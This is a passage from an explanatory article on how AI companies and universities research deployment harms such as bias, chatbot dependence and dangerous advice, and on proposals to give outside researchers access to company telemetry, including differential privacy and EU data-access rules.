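Eloundou and colleagues could not tell how the differences affected users, and they generated new answers instead of examining the ones people had received. Still, the requests came from a product in use, and an outsider could not have obtained most of them. The study was plainly statistical, which counts against another of Strauss and colleagues' claims, that companies increasingly treat bias as a matter of a model's personality and not as a practical statistical problem. Yet the study's abstract contains none of the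 published terms for the eight risk areas, so it would have added nothing to the 4%.

Anthropic had published a study on the subject a year earlier, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023). The study used 70 kinds of yes-or-no question, on matters such as loans, visas and organ transplants, and varied the age, race and gender of the person concerned to produce 9,450 versions. Claude 2.0 was more likely to decide in favour of women, non-binary people and people who were not white than in favour of a 60-year-old white man, and less likely to decide in favour of people over 60. Changes to the prompt, such as adding that discrimination is illegal, removed most of the differences.

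All of those decisions were hypothetical. Tamkin and colleagues call studying real applications the gold standard, but say it is expensive and raises privacy problems. Their paper therefore disproves the claim that only academics study bias, while supporting the broader claim that companies prefer to work before release. The keyword search could also have missed this paper, even though it deals with mortgages and credit cards, because its abstract uses "financing" and the published search terms are "finance" and "financial".

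The cut-off in the charts may explain the overstatement, since a company with a few bias papers would appear to have none. The sorting model may also have put these two under testing. Even so, universities publish much more on bias than companies do, and their work on it has more citations.

### Did nobody study addiction or relationships?

The study also reports that none of the behavioural papers, six corporate and 16 academic, covers addiction or relationships with AI. This may be true of the sample, but such research existed by the end of March 2025.

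In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (25 March 2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues reported an experiment by MIT and OpenAI on these risks. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an emotionally engaging one, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any topic. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more prone to compulsive use, and they socialised less. At the same amount of use, people who spoke to the chatbot were less dependent on it than those who typed, but this advantage faded among heavy users.

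The experiment does not show that heavy use causes loneliness. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot.

In a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations from OpenAI's own records, looking for signs such as loneliness, dependence or the chatbot's use of pet names. They also surveyed over 4,000 users. Most of the people they studied used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways, and a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. The preprint is from April, just after the study period closed, but Fang and colleagues had already cited the work in March.

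The timing partly excuses the authors, because a database may take weeks to list a new paper. But their search would have missed the experiment even with more time. Its title and abstract refer to "AI chatbots" and never to language models or GPT, so it lacks the terms that a paper in OpenAlex needed to enter the dataset. Neither abstract contains "addictive", "persuasion" or any of the other behavioural search terms the study published, since the researchers wrote about "dependence". Fractional authorship would also have reduced OpenAI's share. Four of the 11 authors on each paper worked there, so the two papers together would have added only 0.7 to the corporate count, even though the company supplied the product and the data.

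The abstract of the 2026 *IEEE Access* version gives no percentage for the risk areas but still lists "persuasive and addictive features" among the significant research gaps. That claim is much easier to defend than "none", because two papers at the very end of a five-year period hardly fill a gap.

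## The proposal to open company data, and the response since 2025

Strauss and colleagues want outsiders to have regular access to companies' telemetry. They based the plan on financial regulation, under which firms report their trades. A company with an AI product in a high-risk field would set up a secure connection and use it to send event logs, system traces and documentation of the model. Researchers, auditors and regulators would each see a different amount of the data, and the law would protect both the companies that share it and the people who study it. The plan takes up about a page of the paper, and the AI Disclosures Project calls it "a first pass at a blueprint". Much is still undecided, including which products count as high-risk.

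### One bad answer, followed through the data

Suppose a pharmacy chain's website has a chatbot that runs on a large AI company's model and handles two million conversations a month. In 400 of them, a customer who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks about painkillers, and the chatbot warns against ibuprofen because the combination can cause serious bleeding. In March the AI company updates its model, and the chatbot starts telling 100 of the 400 customers each month that ibuprofen is fine.

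The event logs summarize what the system did, such as how often each safety warning appeared. They would show the warfarin warning falling from about 400 a month to about 300, if someone had set up a separate count for it. For each conversation, the system traces record the customer's question, the leaflet the software looked up, the model's answer and whether a safety filter intervened. They might show that the software found the right leaflet but the new model's answer didn't use it. The documentation gives the model's version, training methods and known limitations, so it would link the March change to the update.

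| Who | Access under the proposal | Use in the pharmacy case |
|---|---|---|
| Verified academics | Limited samples | Look for bad answers in, say, 10,000 conversations |
| Accredited auditors | Searches of the data, under a confidentiality agreement | Pull up every conversation that mentions warfarin |
| Regulators | Legal power to demand records | Order the companies to hand over what they know about the update |

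The limit on samples would make the fault hard for academics to find. The fault affects one conversation in 20,000, so a random sample of 10,000 has a 61% chance of containing no case. Auditors could find all 100 cases if they thought to search for warfarin, but their confidentiality agreement might stop them from telling anyone except the company.

None of the streams would show whether a customer took the ibuprofen and bled. For that, a researcher would need hospital records or a way to contact the customers, and the privacy protection is meant to prevent such links. Telemetry alone would also not show whether chatbots draw people into addictive patterns, which Strauss and colleagues hope it could do. The MIT and OpenAI experiment on loneliness needed questionnaires and random assignment as well as chat records.

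The proposal is also vague about which company has to share data, because it refers only to "firms". In this case the pharmacy chain holds the leaflets and filters, while the AI company knows how it trained the model.

### What the legal protection would cover

The authors compare their plan to the suspicious activity reports that American banks must file about possible crimes. The law shields a bank from civil lawsuits over any report it makes in good faith.

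The comparison with banks is useful, but it doesn't entirely favour the plan. The law also forbids a bank to reveal that a report exists, so only the authorities are informed, whereas Strauss and colleagues want public knowledge. Banks are also required to file. The paper discusses both compelling firms to take part and giving them incentives to do so, but the summary post mentions only encouraging adoption. A voluntary scheme would probably attract the companies with the least to hide.

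The shield's effect on injured customers depends on what it covers. If it only prevents lawsuits over the pharmacy chain's sharing of its logs, a customer can still sue over the advice. If it also protects the chain from claims based on what the logs reveal, the customer may lose the best evidence, or the case. Companies would prefer the broader version. But "Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research" treats lawsuits as an early warning of which harms need research, and broad immunity would weaken that warning.

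### Is the overhead minimal?

Strauss and colleagues say that giving accredited researchers access to the data would impose "minimal overhead" because companies already record it for their own quality control. Monitoring tools such as Langfuse and LangSmith, and the open standard OpenTelemetry, have converged on similar file formats, so companies would mainly need to add some fields and open a connection.

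That deals with the format. The harder part is privacy, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages and never agreed to let a university read it. For the event logs, the authors propose differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one record. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Take a set of conversations *x*, and a second set *x′* that differs only by having one conversation more or less. An analysis *M* satisfies the definition if, for every possible set of results *E*,

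Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, one conversation can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. Analysts usually achieve this by adding random noise to the numbers.

This would do little harm in the pharmacy's case. At ε = 1, the noise typically changes a count by one or two, so a fall from 400 to 300 would still be obvious. Noise does far more harm when an analyst doesn't know in advance what to count and has to look for unexpected problems by grouping conversations by topic.

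Liu and colleagues at Google tested this on a public set of chatbot conversations. Their system groups similar conversations, adds noise to the size of each group, skips groups that look too small and summarises the rest using keywords. With the weakest privacy setting, it found 72% of the topics that an ordinary method found, and with the strictest, it found 8%. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting had a total ε of at least 4, a looser guarantee than in the counting example. A hundred warfarin users among two million conversations are the kind of small group that the system would lose.

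The guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so a patient who asks about warfarin every day gets less protection than the formula indicates. Liu and colleagues list this as an open problem. The methods are improving, though. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) replaced the mathematical grouping step with language models and got more useful results than earlier private methods, especially under strict privacy requirements.

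Differential privacy can't help much with the traces, because a trace is one person's conversation. Strauss et al. call all three streams privacy-protected but name a method only for the first. A company could delete names and places, but if it also deletes the customer's age, dose and other medicines, nobody can tell whether the medical advice was dangerous. Summaries carry some risk too. Anthropic's Clio system strips out personal details and drops small groups, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026) shows that private information can still leak from its output.

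The plan could also expose trade secrets. Traces can reveal the hidden instructions that make one company's chatbot better than another's, and the documentation would describe training methods that AI companies guard closely. Somebody would have to vet researchers, secure the connection and settle disputes over what to remove. The phrase "minimal overhead" fits the file format but little else in the plan, though the plan may well be worth the added work and risk.

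### Reception

The study drew little public response. *New Working Paper From AI Disclosures Project* (Price, 2025) announced it on a library news site by quoting the authors' summary. In its review of the year, the AI Disclosures Project mentions two other listings, one in Hugging Face's Daily Papers, a popular digest of AI research. Published criticism and papers that build on the results are hard to find. Nobody seems to have publicly rechecked how the language model sorted the abstracts.

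The authors corrected one word in the second version of the working paper. The first version said that many high-risk areas were especially under-represented in "Academic" AI research, the reverse of what the counts showed, and the second says "Corporate". This may be the error that Changbai Li reported, although the authors don't say what Li found.

In August 2025 the paper was under review at an Association for Computing Machinery journal on responsible computing. It appeared in *IEEE Access* instead, and the abstract there still includes the recommendation to give outside researchers access to deployment data.

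The AI Disclosures Project seems to have shifted its focus somewhat. In 2025 it planned to work on how governments could use telemetry for confidential audits. By late October 2026, its *Missing Mechanisms for the Human+AI Economy* listed four prototypes, none of them for access to telemetry. They included portable memory for AI systems and a marketplace that pays authors for skills used by AI agents.

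Others have made the broader case for opening company data. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, had already recommended that AI companies build tools for users to donate their chats to researchers, and report publicly on how people use their products. Donation solves the problem of consent, but volunteers may be quite unlike other users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats better access to data on real use as relevant to judging how well safeguards work.

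### What companies have published since

Companies have told the public much more about how people use their products since the study period ended in March 2025. Some of this information covers the harms that "Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research" said the companies neglected.

OpenAI's large study of ChatGPT use is mostly about who uses it and for what. According to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, the researchers analysed more than a million conversations. Software removed personal information, AI models classified the messages and no human read the originals. To study groups of users, the researchers ran pre-approved queries in a secure environment that returned results only for groups of 100 or more. They found that use had become more balanced between men and women, and that better-educated people used ChatGPT more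 for work. We learn little about harm from these findings, but the study shows that a company can build a secure environment fairly close to what Strauss and colleagues want for auditors.

OpenAI's work on users in distress is closer to the authors' concerns. In October 2025, the company estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, and 0.15% signs of emotional dependence on the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI warned that the estimates were rough and the groups overlapped. It had also worked with more than 170 mental health experts to change the model, and OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive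 conversations* (2025) reports that this reduced unsatisfactory answers, as defined by OpenAI, by 65–80%.

A company kept quiet by fear of lawsuits would be unlikely to publish these numbers. But OpenAI released them while announcing that it had improved the product, which is when one would expect a company to be frank.

Anthropic's study of disempowerment, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), is probably the best counterexample to the claim that companies ignore harms in use. It covers 1.5 million interactions on the Claude.ai consumer site from 12 to 19 December 2025. An automated system looked for conversations that could leave people less able to judge things for themselves, for instance by distorting their view of reality. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for such distortion, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Conversations in which the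 harm appeared to have happened were rarer. Software development made up about 40% of use and carried little risk, so an average over all conversations would understate the risk in the others. At 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 would have severe potential for distortion.

All three studies concern consumers. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) covers business customers, whom Strauss et al. said Clio ignored. The report combines usage data from firms with a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 of them. But it is about adoption and where AI is delivering value, so it would not help anyone find the pharmacy chatbot's bad advice.

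The companies generally focus on work and give other subjects less attention. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares studies by Anthropic (about 1 million conversations), Microsoft (about 200,000) and OpenAI (about 1 million). All three matched the conversations to entries in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), recent usage reports by two AI companies don't mention erotic content, a surprising omission.

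### Has reporting on social harms improved?

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides an independent check of release documents, which Strauss and colleagues left out of their counts. The researchers scored 186 reports that developers published with new models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders, on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of the people who label data. A report got 0 for a subject it left out and 3 for an evaluation described in enough detail to understand.

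Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because Reuel and colleagues found the outside sources by searching for evaluations of these subjects. A paper about bias will describe its bias tests in detail, while a release report is scored on all seven subjects and can score zero on any of them.

Meta described its bias tests well for its early language models but only vaguely for its latest, and Google and Anthropic showed similar declines. This evidence comes from different documents than those Strauss and colleagues used, and it supports their claim that corporate attention to bias has waned. The decline was uneven, however. The average score for bias fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and rose to 1.09 in the third, though each average covers only a small number of models.

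Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One, at a for-profit developer, said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies skip environmental reporting because they don't want to look bad. These interviews are more direct evidence about motives than a count of papers, though ten is a small sample. Like Strauss and colleagues, Reuel and colleagues suggest legal safe harbours. They deliberately left out harms that depend on how people use a model, so their results can't show whether research on deployed products has grown.

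A smaller review, *Implementing AI Governance* (Khan, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2026), complicates the contrast between companies and universities. It compared academic writing on how organisations govern AI with "grey literature", meaning practical guides and reports published outside journals. The academics tended to stress principles and checks before deployment, while the practical guides more often dealt with oversight afterwards. A search of research papers may therefore miss some of what people know about running AI products safely.

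### What outsiders can get

Independent researchers still have only limited data to work with. Many rely on WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT's models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) uses 100,000 of these conversations to study how chatbots fail without anyone noticing. They date from April 2023 to May 2024, so the models were badly out of date by the time the paper appeared. A later release has over three million conversations, but the volunteers were not typical users.

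Reuel helps to lead another attempt, the AI Observatory. Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that it pools seven existing datasets, with 24,521 conversations from 5,000 people using 52 models. Reuel told Guo about the companies' own reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." The Observatory is a start, but it is very small. At the rate Anthropic found, it would contain about 19 conversations with severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, spread over dozens of models and three years.

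Researchers can get more data by working with a company. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an academic collaboration with Anthropic, analyses 249,834 Claude.ai conversations. Anthropic ran Clio on the chats itself and, before sharing the data, removed the fewer than 5% of conversations that broke its usage policies. This is reasonable for a study of collaboration, but it would make the data unsuitable for studying misuse. The classifications also needed checking, since the AI model's labels agreed with human labels only 56% of the time in a first comparison on a small set of WildChat conversations.

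Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires some companies to give approved researchers internal data, on request, to study risks to society. The detailed procedure has applied since October 2025. The requirement covers only services that the European Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines, so it fits AI features inside Google Search better than a pharmacy's chatbot, even if the chatbot gives dangerous advice. ChatGPT is harder to classify because it works partly as a search engine and partly as a platform where users share custom chatbots.

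Oliver Marsh, who has led technology research at the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, sought chatbot data without such a right before the 2024 regional elections in Germany. He and his colleagues wanted to know what voters were asking chatbots so that they could test the answers to realistic questions. They asked Microsoft, Google and OpenAI how often certain election terms appeared in prompts. Because the law was not yet fully working, they had to rely on persuasion. Marsh (2026) recounts in *We Need Google Trends for AI* that Microsoft supplied some counts for specific keywords, mostly by month. Election prompts rose from 2,000–4,000 per state in August to over 6,000 in September, but the researchers couldn't see what people had asked or refine their request.

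Two years later, Marsh thinks outsiders still lack this basic information. OpenAI and Anthropic now run public dashboards and Google has published results from its usage data, but the companies choose which questions to study and focus on work-related use. Marsh wants something like Google Trends, the free tool that shows how often people search for a term. A harmful answer that appears 1% of the time matters far more if millions of people ask the question than if almost nobody does.

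Publishing these counts is a much smaller request than the one Strauss and colleagues make, and much easier to grant. The counts would show how many people ask about warfarin and ibuprofen. A researcher could then ask the chatbot the same question a few hundred times and estimate how many of those people get dangerous advice, without reading their conversations. The method works less well where answers depend on a user's history, and it would miss the pharmacy's chatbot unless the counts covered products built by other businesses. Someone would still need the traces for those cases.
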